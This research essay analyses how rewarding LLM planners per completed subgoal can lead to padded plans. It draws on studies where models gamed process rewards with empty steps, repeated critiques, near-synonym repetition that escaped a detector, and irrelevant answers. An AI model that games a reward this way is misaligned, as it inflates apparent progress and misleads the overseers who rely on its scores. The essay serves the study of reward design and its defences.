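In a group with both successes and failures, λ does not cancel, and a small value gives substantial protection. The table uses the same four subgoal counts but also shows the results if the plans with five and six subgoals fail.

| Advantage at λ = 0.01 | 4 subgoals | 5 subgoals | 6 subgoals | 9 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed, divided by the standard deviation | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
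| All succeed, not divided | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Only 4 and 9 succeed, divided | 0.95 | −1.01 | −0.99 | 1.05 |
| Only 4 and 9 succeed, success and count normalized separately | −0.07 | −1.53 | −1.00 | 2.60 |

The gap between the two successful plans is 2.67 when all four rollouts succeed, but only 0.10 when some fail. This fits the finding in *MO-GRPO* (2025) that the standard method favours whichever reward varies most. When success varies at all, it varies far more than 0.01 times the subgoal count.

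The advantage alone doesn't determine how much a model's behaviour changes. Gwak and Ritter point out that the size of an update also depends on the gradients, on limits the training code places on each update, and on any penalty for moving away from the original model. A strong tie-breaker isn't always harmful, either. In their experiment, which trained a small model on 30 competition problems, the better of two bonuses raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over the same method without a bonus. A tie-breaker can help if it favours better reasoning, but the number of completed subgoals is a poor measure of plan quality.

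### What changes without the division

Under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, the four successful rollouts get advantages of −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.03. These are proportional to λ, so a smaller λ now weakens the push towards longer plans. *GDPO* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 also omits the division.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first group represents much larger differences in quality, but the division gives both groups the same advantages. In the paper's experiments, training without the division improved faster and reached higher rewards. This supports dropping the division for graded rewards in general, but it is weak evidence about padding, because a planner that learned to pad would also reach higher rewards.

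Removing the division weakens the incentive but doesn't eliminate it. When every rollout in a group succeeds, the longest plan still gets the highest reward, and no difference in success offsets that advantage. Even a small effect can add up over thousands of updates. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, which could restore some of the effect if most groups had no variation in success.

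Some methods for combining rewards could make padding worse. *GDPO* says the usual practice is to add all the rewards together before normalizing, and criticizes this for discarding information. Suppose a group has two rollouts, with one yes-or-no reward for success and another for completing an extra subgoal. A rollout that beats the other on both rewards gets an advantage of 1. It would get the same advantage if the two tied on success and it beat the other on the extra subgoal.

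Normalizing each reward separately avoids this but can give the count as much influence as success. In the last row of the table, the successful plan with four subgoals gets a slightly negative advantage because it is the shortest. Multiplying the count's advantage by λ after normalizing would prevent this, whereas multiplying the count by λ before normalizing would have no effect.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes weighting each objective more heavily the further it is from its maximum, so that training concentrates on what the model has yet to learn. This makes sense if every objective is worth maximizing. But a subgoal count has no natural maximum, so the weighting would presumably shift training towards raising the count just as the planner became reliable at the task.

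### Conditions for the argument

The argument applies only if the planner can influence the units that earn the reward. In the competition-problem experiment by Clay and colleagues, a judge gave credit for five specific parts of the known solution, so writing more steps could not create a sixth. This safeguard depends on knowing the solution in advance, which is rarely possible for the tasks people give planners.

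Even when the designer chooses which kinds of steps earn reward, a model can pad its plan if it can repeat those steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a model rewarded for each field it fills in on a web form can learn to keep filling in fields without ever submitting the form.

Padding a plan increases the reward only if the completion check also accepts trivial subgoals. If the check only tests whether the executor did what the subgoal described, "re-read the user's request" will pass every time. Testing whether the subgoal brought the task closer to success might exclude it, but that is much harder to judge.

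The planner must also produce some plans during training that are longer or easier than the others, because training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. Clay and colleagues showed this by rewarding models for producing a film quotation. Models that never produced it before training never learned it from a reward for the exact words. A model with 1.7 billion parameters initially produced it 0.48% of the time. This rose to only 10% with the exact-words reward, but to nearly 50% with a reward for getting closer to the wording.

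A count reward resembles the reward for getting closer because it increases with each additional subgoal. If a planner usually writes four subgoals but sometimes writes five, training can build on the longer plans, so the planner doesn't have to stumble on a plan with 20 trivial subgoals. This condition is probably easy to meet, given that the untrained Qwen model already wrote many surplus subgoals. A planner restricted to exactly three subgoals, like the one in SGA-ACR, couldn't lengthen its plans, but it could still choose easier subgoals.

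Finally, padding requires that the planner lose no more by adding a subgoal than it gains in reward. Besides explicit penalties, d in the padding condition includes any lost chance of success, as when a long plan uses up the allowed tokens before the executor reaches the last lookup. This loss limits padding only on tasks that the planner had some chance of completing. If it always fails a task, it can fill the whole token allowance with trivial subgoals without reducing its chance of success.

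## What training runs have shown

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains two copies of a planner, rewards only one of them for each completed subgoal, and compares the lengths of their plans. The evidence comes from training runs that partly resemble this experiment. The most similar run trained a planner with a bonus for creating subagents, but its developers published no measurements of padding. The clearest measurements come from models that received a score for each step of mathematical reasoning, but these models are less like planners.

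### Kimi K2.5 and spurious parallelism

The orchestrator's reward in *Kimi K2.5* included a bonus for creating subagents. Such a bonus can lead to spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator pads its plan with surplus subagents. The Kimi Team's wording suggests that they saw this happen, but they don't report how many surplus subagents appeared or how much accuracy suffered.

Their safeguard, a reward weighted by λ₂ for the share of subagents that finish, may not prevent this. The share falls if the orchestrator creates subagents that fail, but it can rise if the extra subtasks are trivial. Suppose each subgoal in the running example goes to its own subagent, which counts as finished if it completes the subgoal. Six trivial subtasks would then raise the share from 77.5% to 91%, just as they raise the completion rate. The padded plan would presumably also earn a larger bonus for creating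 subagents. The Kimi Team don't say whether their orchestrator ever did this.

How much room there is for padding depends on how the reward terms are defined, which the published formula doesn't specify. The Kimi Team call the λ₁ term an "instantiation reward", which suggests that creating a subagent is enough to earn it. In his survey, Zhang describes the same term as a reward for real speedup over a serial baseline, which a trivial subagent wouldn't earn. He also describes the λ₂ term as rewarding subagents for terminating, while the Kimi Team describe it as rewarding completed subtasks. If terminating were enough, a subagent that returned an empty answer would also earn the reward.

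Reducing both weights to zero during training is a stronger safeguard. Once they reach zero, padding earns no reward, and if each surplus subagent slightly lowers the chance of success, the remaining reward favours plans without it. But if surplus subagents do no harm, the outcome reward is the same with or without them. Training then puts no pressure on the orchestrator to stop creating them, unless something else discourages them, such as the Kimi Team's limit on the length of the slowest parallel branch.

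The speed of the reduction could also matter. If the training code divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, a bonus keeps nearly all its influence on groups with equal outcomes until its weight is almost zero. Zhang notes that the Kimi Team have not disclosed the exact schedule, or enough detail about the optimizer, the data and the ablations (runs that leave out one component to measure its effect) for others to reproduce the training.

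The published results are encouraging but inconclusive. Accuracy and the level of parallelism both rose gradually during training, as expected if the orchestrator was learning to divide tasks well, although surplus subagents could account for some of the rise in parallelism. On broad search tasks, the system scored 79.0% with subagents and 72.8% with a single agent, and it was up to 4.5 times faster with subagents. This is good evidence for using parallel subagents, but it doesn't show the effect of the bonus because it doesn't compare orchestrators trained with and without one.

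People who train groups of agents seem to be familiar with similar problems. Zhang lists five failures, including "tool-spam", in which a model rewarded for successful tool calls makes many redundant ones. In another, models scored on each message write longer messages. He says published work has reported all five and directly measured at least two.

### Planners that learn from a better target

Rewarding a planner for its subgoals doesn't always make its plans longer. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to break up questions that need several searches, and rewarded them for how well they divided each question. The reward rose during training while the average response became shorter. The paper interprets this as the model learning to avoid over-splitting and redundant planning.

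Response length is only a rough measure of this, since a model can write the same number of subtasks in fewer words. The paper also compares some of the trained model's plans with those of the original 7-billion-parameter model, and describes the trained model's plans as free of redundant steps. A few chosen examples can't show how common redundant steps were, but they fit the paper's interpretation.

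A formula from *GlobalRAG* (2025), which trains a model on the same kind of question, shows how a reward for subgoals can avoid paying for padding. It compares the model's plan with a reference plan:

reward = (sum of answer scores for matched subgoals) ÷ (number of subgoals in the reference plan)

The answer score measures how closely the model's answer to a subgoal agrees with the reference answer. A subgoal that matches nothing in the reference plan earns zero, and the model can't change the denominator. In the running example, the straightforward plan would earn 0.775 on average, and adding six trivial subgoals would not change this. Omitting one of the 0.7 lookups would lower the reward to 0.60, although it would raise the ordinary completion rate to 0.80.

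This reward neither rewards nor penalizes padding, so it wouldn't shorten a plan that was already too long. It also requires a reference plan with answers for every training task, and a good plan that takes a different route could earn very little. These drawbacks are acceptable for questions with known intermediate answers, but they are much harder to deal with in an open-ended task such as writing software.

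HIPIF has no expert subgoals to learn from. Besides penalizing clear errors, Diao and colleagues look for unreliable subgoals within successful rollouts. They reason that a successful rollout should contain a sequence of subgoals that can support the task, so any others are candidates for a penalty. This is close to looking for padding, but unlike the removal test, it doesn't involve rerunning the task without the suspect subgoal.

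The HIPIF paper describes loops of repeated actions as a common failure. HIPIF never rewarded the model for completing subgoals, so repetition in a trained planner doesn't prove that a per-step reward caused it.

### More reward for a fixed list of subtasks

The nearest controlled experiment comes from robotics. *StructRL* varied the amount of intermediate reward while keeping the subtasks the same. In the version with an average of 14 subtasks per task, one robot trained with a cap on the total intermediate reward per rollout, and another trained without it. Both had the same 224 completion signals and the same dependencies between subtasks. The success rate was about 3.6 percentage points lower without the cap.

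The timing of the reward also mattered. In the version with an average of five subtasks, moving the completion signals to earlier points in the robot's motion lowered the success rate from 50.4% to 47.4%. If a robot is rewarded as soon as it reaches towards a bowl, for example, the reward does less to train it to pick the bowl up properly.

The robot couldn't add subtasks, so padding can't explain either result, and there was no plan length to measure. A large total of intermediate reward can therefore do harm even when the learner doesn't control the list, perhaps because finishing the task is then a smaller share of the available reward. The effects are modest, and the reported spread covers three evaluation runs at one point in training, which may understate how much the results would vary across training runs.

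### A critic that repeated itself

A model that writes critiques resembles a planner in that it writes a list and its reward depends on how another model judges the items. The critic in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* first learned to write too many critiques because its reward measured only recall. Its developers then switched to a reward based on F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's critiques that match a human one. Unmatched critiques lower precision, so the change should have discouraged extra critiques.

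After long training, however, the responses became extremely long, and the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The critic had learned to repeat the same critique, probably because the comparison counted each copy as a separate match. Suppose a person made four criticisms and the critic makes two, one of which matches. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 score is 0.33. If it adds eight copies of the matching critique, its precision rises to 0.9 and its F1 score to 0.39, although it hasn't found anything new.

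The developers then told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. They report all this as a practical lesson and give no measurements, so the severity of the problem is unclear. Still, the case shows that penalizing unmatched items is not enough if the model can duplicate matched ones. A planner could do the same by repeating an easy subgoal that the completion check already accepts.

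### Step scores that led to empty steps

In the best-documented case of padding, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on mathematics problems (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*). They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that estimates expected return with a second network instead of comparing rollouts in a group. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer, and a process reward model added a score of up to 1 for each reasoning step.

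The number of steps and the length of the solutions both increased sharply. One question asked for the tenth term of a sequence. The solution began with steps such as "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97 although it identified no numbers. Later steps contained only a single word or an emoji. The total return was 146.42, and since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had well over 100 steps.

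Padding increased the return because of how the reward was weighted. Gao and colleagues multiplied the step scores by 1 and the reward for a correct answer by 5, so six empty steps scoring 0.97 each would add more reward than a correct answer. Even the step "nothing", which scored 0.13, increased the return, and 39 such steps would outweigh a correct answer. If a correct answer counts as 1, λ in the padding condition is 0.2. The reward had no direct penalty for extra steps, so an extra step increased the expected return unless it reduced the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.2 times its score.

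The process reward model's training data may also have contributed. To label a step, the researchers had another model complete the solution eight times from that point, and they marked the step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. This procedure tests whether the solution can still succeed rather than whether the latest step helped. It would therefore tend to mark an empty step as correct, since such a step usually doesn't prevent the model from reaching the right answer.

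To confirm that the process reward model favoured padding, Gao and colleagues added surplus steps to a reference solution. Adding nonsense steps at the end, or repeating a step from the middle, produced a much higher return than the original solution. The added steps did nothing for the solution, so better reasoning can't explain the increase.

The table shows how accuracy changed on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Greedy accuracy comes from always choosing the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy from choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. The table also includes two repairs, called Clip and Delta.

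| Reward during training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correct answer and step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correct answer and normalized step scores, after two epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Correct answer and normalized step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
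| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

After one epoch, or pass through the training problems, the model trained on raw step scores was less than half as accurate as the untrained model under greedy decoding. Rewarding correct answers throughout training didn't prevent this drop. Normalizing the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the damage. A short experiment would have missed it, because after two epochs the model still performed about as well as one rewarded only for correct answers.

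A reward for each step can also discourage a model from finishing. Suppose a code-repair agent earns 1 for submitting a working fix and 0.1 for each test run, with a limit of 20 actions. If it has a working fix after five actions, it earns 1 by submitting immediately but 2.4 by running the tests 14 times first. It earns 1.5 even if it spends all 15 remaining actions on tests and never submits. In the work he reviewed up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained a group of agents to decide when to stop.

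### How Clip and Delta change the return

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and then replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold gets a reward of zero, and a step that scores below it gets a penalty, so adding steps can never increase the total. When Gao and colleagues padded solutions themselves by repeating a section, the return fell further as the repeated section got longer.

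Clip would stop a planner from padding its plans but could encourage it to omit subgoals. Suppose the subgoals in the running example have estimated chances of completion of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.75. The two lookups at 0.7 each incur a penalty of 0.05, for a total of −0.10. Adding trivial subgoals leaves the total at −0.10, but omitting one of those lookups improves it to −0.05. The outcome reward would easily outweigh this small gain here, but not on a task the planner nearly always fails.

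Delta uses the difference between neighbouring scores. Let s₁ to s_K be the scores of a solution's K steps. The reward for step k is

- s_k − s_(k+1) for every step before the last two;
- s_k for the second-to-last step;
- 0 for the last step, which relies on the reward for a correct answer.

The reward subtracts the next step's score from the current step's score. A progress reward would instead reward a rise in score from one step to the next, as do schemes based on a potential function, which estimates how close each state is to success.

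The credit for a step is the return from that step onwards. Under Delta, most of the terms cancel:

(s_k − s_(k+1)) + (s_(k+1) − s_(k+2)) + … + s_(K−1) = s_k

The return from each step is therefore the reward for a correct answer plus, for every step but the last, that step's own score times its weight.

If a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.95 and 0.8, and training simply adds the scores, the step rewards contribute 3.35 to the return from the first step. Inserting an empty step that scores 0.98 right after the first would raise this to 4.33. Under Delta, the rewards for the original four steps are 0.2, −0.25, 0.95 and 0. The step rewards then contribute 0.9 to the return from the first step with or without the empty step, so padding no longer raises the return for the steps before it.

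Delta still leaves some incentive for padding, because an empty step receives credit for its own score. Suppose the model can either write a necessary step that scores 0.7 now, or write an empty step that scores 0.98 and leave the necessary one for later. If both choices lead to the same chance of a correct answer, the empty step gets 0.28 more credit. A planner trained this way could still learn to put "re-read the user's request" before a difficult lookup. The accuracy figures show no sign of harm from this, but they don't measure how many surplus steps remained.

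Gao and colleagues tested the two repairs together on six models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. Most of the models did slightly better than with the correct-answer reward alone, and the change in greedy accuracy on MATH ranged from a loss of 0.42 percentage points to a gain of 0.86. They don't report how much results varied between repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The repairs clearly prevented the collapse, but there is weaker evidence that the step scores then added much to accuracy.

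### Summed rewards that taught a model to plan without solving

Cheng and colleagues found a different failure with summed step rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model that had learned from human judgements of individual steps. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

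With the approximation to the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps. The paper reports an average accuracy of 49.3% with process rewards only, 53.3% with correct answers added for a tenth of the problems, and 48.3% with correct answers alone for all the problems. With dense rewards, training also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. This is the best evidence here that step rewards can help if they don't accumulate.

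The model trained only on process rewards has a reported average of 49.3%, but its five listed benchmark scores average 48.3%, so it may have done no better than the model trained on correct answers. The combined method's lead here comes almost entirely from one benchmark, on which it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60.0%. However, it also had the highest average on the two other models that Cheng and colleagues trained. All these averages come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show any later decline.

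Under summed rewards, the model learned to write about solving problems without solving them, which Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving". When asked to add three trigonometric fractions, for example, it listed seven steps, such as choosing identities and combining terms, but never substituted a number or calculated anything. It had learned to write a kind of step that scored well, not simply to write more steps.

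Their calculation for another response, with three steps of preparation followed by six steps of solution, some of them wrong, shows how this happens. Under the sum, each step's credit includes the scores of all later steps. Without the comparison with other responses, the preparation steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps received negative credits. The first solution step had a score of 0.90, but later errors brought its credit down to −0.17. Training would therefore make preparation more likely and even a good start on the solution less likely. Under the approximate minimum, all nine steps received negative credits, and the step with the first error received the largest penalty.

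The range of the scores probably explains why this model didn't pad its solutions the way Gao and colleagues observed. Their process reward model gave even meaningless steps a positive score, so any extra step increased the return. Cheng and colleagues used one that gave incorrect steps negative scores, so describing a calculation was safer than attempting it.

A planner could face the same choice. Suppose it earns 1 for each completed subgoal and loses 1 for each failed one. A lookup that succeeds 70% of the time is worth 0.4 on average, but one that succeeds 5% of the time is worth −0.9. Without a strong outcome reward, the planner would earn more reward by leaving out the hard lookup and padding the plan with subgoals such as "decide which sources to consult".

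### One long step, and then no steps

Training can also push a model towards too few steps. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they tried a step-level baseline. Training subtracts a baseline from a reward to judge whether the reward was better than expected. Their baseline was the average reward per step in the other responses to the same problem. They subtracted it for each step, so a response with more steps lost more.

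Suppose a response's rewards add up to 0.8 and the other responses average 0.2 per step. If the response has one step, its advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but with four steps and the same total, its advantage is 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0. The model learned to produce a single step with very many tokens.

The software used blank lines to separate steps, so the model could reduce its response to one step by leaving them out. In the published example, it worked through a geometry problem at length, but the process reward model received the whole solution as one step and could not score its parts separately. A planner that loses reward for each subgoal could similarly write a single subgoal, "complete the task". The plan would look concise by subgoal count, but the executor would lose any benefit from dividing the task. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the baseline over tokens and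 dividing by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response.

With the approximate minimum, reward hacking still appeared at training step 270 when process rewards were the only rewards. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the model began to give irrelevant answers such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no answer at all. The process reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so it did not detect that the solution had ended and gave these responses high scores.

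This happened in every experiment that relied only on the process reward. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept the main training run stable. The irrelevant answers are an extreme case of omission, like a plan reduced to one trivial subgoal.

### Repetition that escaped a detector

In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with correct answers for some problems and doubled the process rewards. Training still collapsed at step 365, so having correct answers did not guarantee stability. For most of the run, incorrect responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no obvious damage. From step 361, some responses that the answer checker accepted were also highly repetitive or reached the length limit.

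Each of these responses earned the full reward for a correct answer, which reinforced the repetition along with the solution. Extra text doesn't change an outcome reward as long as the answer is right, and the process reward model had not learned to penalize repetition. Doubling the process rewards may have made the collapse more likely, but there was no matching run with the usual weight to test this.

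Cheng and colleagues then tried treating highly repetitive correct responses as wrong. Their detector looked for long stretches of identical text in different parts of a response. This didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. A planner could get past a check for duplicate subgoals in the same way, by following "re-read the user's request" with "review what the user asked for". The removal test would identify both as padding, but it takes far too much compute to run on every training rollout.

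### Whether the scores or the sum caused the failures

Two competing explanations for these results suggest different remedies. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest that process reward models are prone to reward hacking because their scores are noisy, possibly because too few steps are labelled. If that is right, developers should concentrate on improving the scores. Cheng and colleagues identify summing the per-step rewards as the main cause, in which case even good scores would lead to reward hacking.

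The collapse at training step 25 supports Cheng and colleagues' explanation, since the same process reward model worked much better when they stopped adding up its scores. The irrelevant answers at step 270 support Liu and colleagues' explanation, because a more reliable model would not have given "Happy Birthday" a high score. Both explanations can be right about different stages of training.

For planners, the sum may be the more stubborn problem, because even a completion check that makes no mistakes will pass a trivial subgoal.

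## How padded plans compare with length and verbosity bias

A planner's output can get longer even if its reward gives no credit for extra subgoals. The judge or reward model may give longer answers higher scores, or the training code may treat long and short answers differently when their scores are equal. Researchers have studied both effects more closely than padding in planners. Either could make plans look padded, but each needs a different remedy.

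### Reward models and judges that prefer long answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect pairs of answers with the better one labelled. They train a reward model to predict the labels, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on web questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

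Longer answers might earn higher rewards because they are better, so *A Long Way to Go* compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, using bins 20 tokens wide. Within these bins, only 2% of the gain in reward remained for web questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

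reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

On web questions, a panel of OpenAI models chose the resulting answers over the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from training with the reward model. The panel may have been biased towards long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

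The preference data only weakly favored longer answers. On web questions, the longer answer was labeled as better 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most examples and relied on a few easy ones where the longer answer usually won. Balancing the data by length produced shorter answers that the panel preferred on technical questions, but it barely reduced the correlation in conversations.

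Newer reward models can instead be biased against verbose answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or verbose (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose correctly when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose.

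Results for language models that act as judges are also mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias of about 0.01 or less in all 21 judges it tested, but it used only one scoring rubric and one way of varying length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five usually preferred the longer answer when it was more complete, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of combined text and images were more vulnerable to verbosity than to the order of the answers.

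A developer who uses a model to judge plans therefore can't assume they know whether it will favour long ones. The simplest check is to give the judge padded and unpadded versions of the same plans before training. Length may not be the only feature that matters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also found that preference models overweighted structure and jargon, so a long numbered list of subgoals could score well partly because it looks organized.

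### Training losses that depend on length

Training can change the length of answers even when the reward ignores length. GRPO averages the training loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. Each token therefore receives a push proportional to

advantage ÷ number of tokens in the answer

In the earlier group, one rollout succeeds with an advantage of 1.73 and three fail with advantages of −0.58. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives a failed answer a push of −0.0058 per token at 100 tokens, but only −0.00145 at 400. For a successful answer, the push is 0.0173 per token at 100 tokens and 0.0043 at 400. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this division encourages short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens, so the push per token no longer depends on the answer's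 length.

The paper tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that earned a reward only for correct answers to mathematics problems. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO kept lengthening them after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. All five open-source PPO implementations that the paper examined also divided by answer length, so the problem isn't confined to GRPO.

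Later work supports the mechanism, but the size of the effect varies. In *R²PO* (2026), incorrect answers under GRPO grew from 281 to 295 tokens between early and late training, while correct ones stayed at 212. This is a small change, measured on only 100 questions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO's incorrect answers were much longer than its correct ones on one small model. This gap is weak evidence on its own, because answers to hard questions tend to be both long and wrong. More directly, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained on correct answers alone.

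The clearest evidence comes from *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which compared training runs that differed only in the loss. GRPO made a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model's answers longer, while a related method called GSPO made them shorter. GSPO discards a whole answer if the model's probability of producing it has changed too much. With the usual settings, it discards more incorrect answers than correct ones, so the push towards short correct answers dominates.

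Multiplying each answer's loss by its length removed this bias. In a text-only model of the same size, average length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 41.3%. The longer answers may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from other effects of the new loss. When Liu and colleagues kept GSPO's loss but added harder mathematics problems to the training data, the vision-language model's answers grew instead of shrinking, so length can depend on the tasks as well as the loss.

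There is no consensus on how best to average the loss. *VL Norm* (2025) shows that the random variation in an answer's gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length, which is a reason to divide by length. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO reduces the bias but makes updates noisier. Averaging over all the tokens in a group instead gives each token equal weight, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that incorrect answers then have more influence on the update if they are longer than correct ones.

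Even when a planner is trained only on task success, a loss that divides by length may favour longer plans on tasks the planner usually fails, because a failed rollout with a long plan receives a smaller penalty per token. An experiment on count rewards should therefore use the same loss for both copies of the planner.

With a count reward, dividing by length can weaken the push towards padding without reversing it. In the earlier group of four successful plans, the shortest plan, with four subgoals, had an advantage of −1.07, and the longest, with nine, had 1.60. If each subgoal takes 20 tokens and the rollout contains nothing else, dividing by length gives −0.0134 and 0.0089 per token, so training still makes the longest plan more likely and the shortest less likely.

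### What the biases share with padding

A reward model that prefers long answers and a reward that counts completed subgoals both use a simple feature as a proxy for quality. The feature may be informative at first, since longer answers were slightly more likely to win in the preference data, and a planner that completes more items from a fixed list of necessary subgoals is usually closer to success. Once training rewards the feature, the model can produce more of it without improving anything else. A loss that divides by length, by contrast, changes how strongly training responds to a score that may be perfectly accurate, so it uses no such proxy.

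How a model pads its output depends on what earns credit. A verbose model can earn a higher score by adding an example or restating a point, but a planner rewarded for the number of subgoals it completes gains nothing from extra words within a subgoal. To earn more, it has to add another subgoal that passes the completion check, even a very short one.

The remedy also depends on where the score comes from. If a reward model scores an answer too highly because it is long, better preference data or a better model could correct the mistake. Padding can increase the reward even when the completion check is perfect, so the designer would have to change what gets rewarded.

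Extra subgoals can also have much larger effects than extra words. A verbose answer takes longer to write and read, but the executor has to act on each subgoal. An eight-token subgoal such as "search again to confirm the first fact" could lead to several searches and thousands of tokens of retrieved text. In other tasks, a needless subgoal might lead the executor to send a second email or overwrite a file. A penalty on the planner's own tokens would not account for the executor's extra work or its side effects.

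### When token length and subgoal count move apart

A plan with more subgoals can be shorter than one with fewer. Ten subgoals of 8 tokens each take 80 tokens, while four subgoals of 60 tokens each take 240. Related systems have produced both very short and very long steps. The mathematics model that Gao and colleagues trained wrote steps of a single word, while one of Cheng and colleagues' models put a whole solution into one long step.

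A token penalty can therefore leave padding in place. Suppose a planner receives a reward of 1 for success and 0.01 for each completed subgoal, and loses a fixed amount for each token. Adding a trivial 8-token subgoal raises the reward unless the penalty is at least 0.00125 per token. At that rate, cutting a useful subgoal from 60 tokens to 8 raises the reward by 0.065. The planner would gain from this cut even if the vaguer instruction lowered the chance of success by six percentage points.

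A limit on subgoals has the opposite weakness, because a planner restricted to four subgoals can write hundreds of tokens for each or combine several jobs into one. The plan would stay within the limit, but the executor would receive longer instructions and perhaps just as much needless work.

There is some evidence from ordinary language models that penalizing one feature can shift the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to answer length from the reward. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

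Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty probably caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score poorly. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on a planner, but the result is a good reason to measure more than the feature a penalty targets.

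### Measurements that tell them apart

Four measurements would distinguish most of these changes: the number of subgoals, tokens per subgoal, actions per subgoal, and the chance of success after removing the suspect material. The table gives these measurements for the four-fact report, using invented token and action counts. Each lookup takes three actions and each trivial subgoal one. The last plan adds a reliable check, with one retry, after each of the two lookups that succeed with probability 0.7.

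| Plan | Subgoals | Tokens per subgoal | Total tokens | Actions per subgoal | Chance of success | Chance after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 4 | 20 | 80 | 3 | 0.353 | – |
| Six trivial subgoals added, all subgoals brief | 10 | 8 | 80 | 1.8 | 0.353 | 0.353 (trivial subgoals deleted) |
| Each lookup split into three | 12 | 8 | 96 | 1 | 0.353 | 0.353 (pieces merged) |
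| Wordier instructions | 4 | 60 | 240 | 3 | 0.353 | 0.353 (extra words cut) |
| Two useful checks added | 6 | 20 | 120 | 2.6 | 0.596 | 0.353 (checks deleted) |

The padded plan has as many tokens as the straightforward one, so a chart of output length during training would show no change. The executor's actions rise from 12 to 18, but actions per subgoal fall from 3 to 1.8 because the trivial subgoals lower the average. Someone who saw only the average might think the executor had become more efficient, so it is safer to report the total number of actions as well.

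Splitting the lookups also produces many short subgoals, but the total stays at 12 actions. The two useful checks look like mild padding on the first three measures, and only the last column shows that they matter. A developer could run the removal test on a sample of plans from before and after training.

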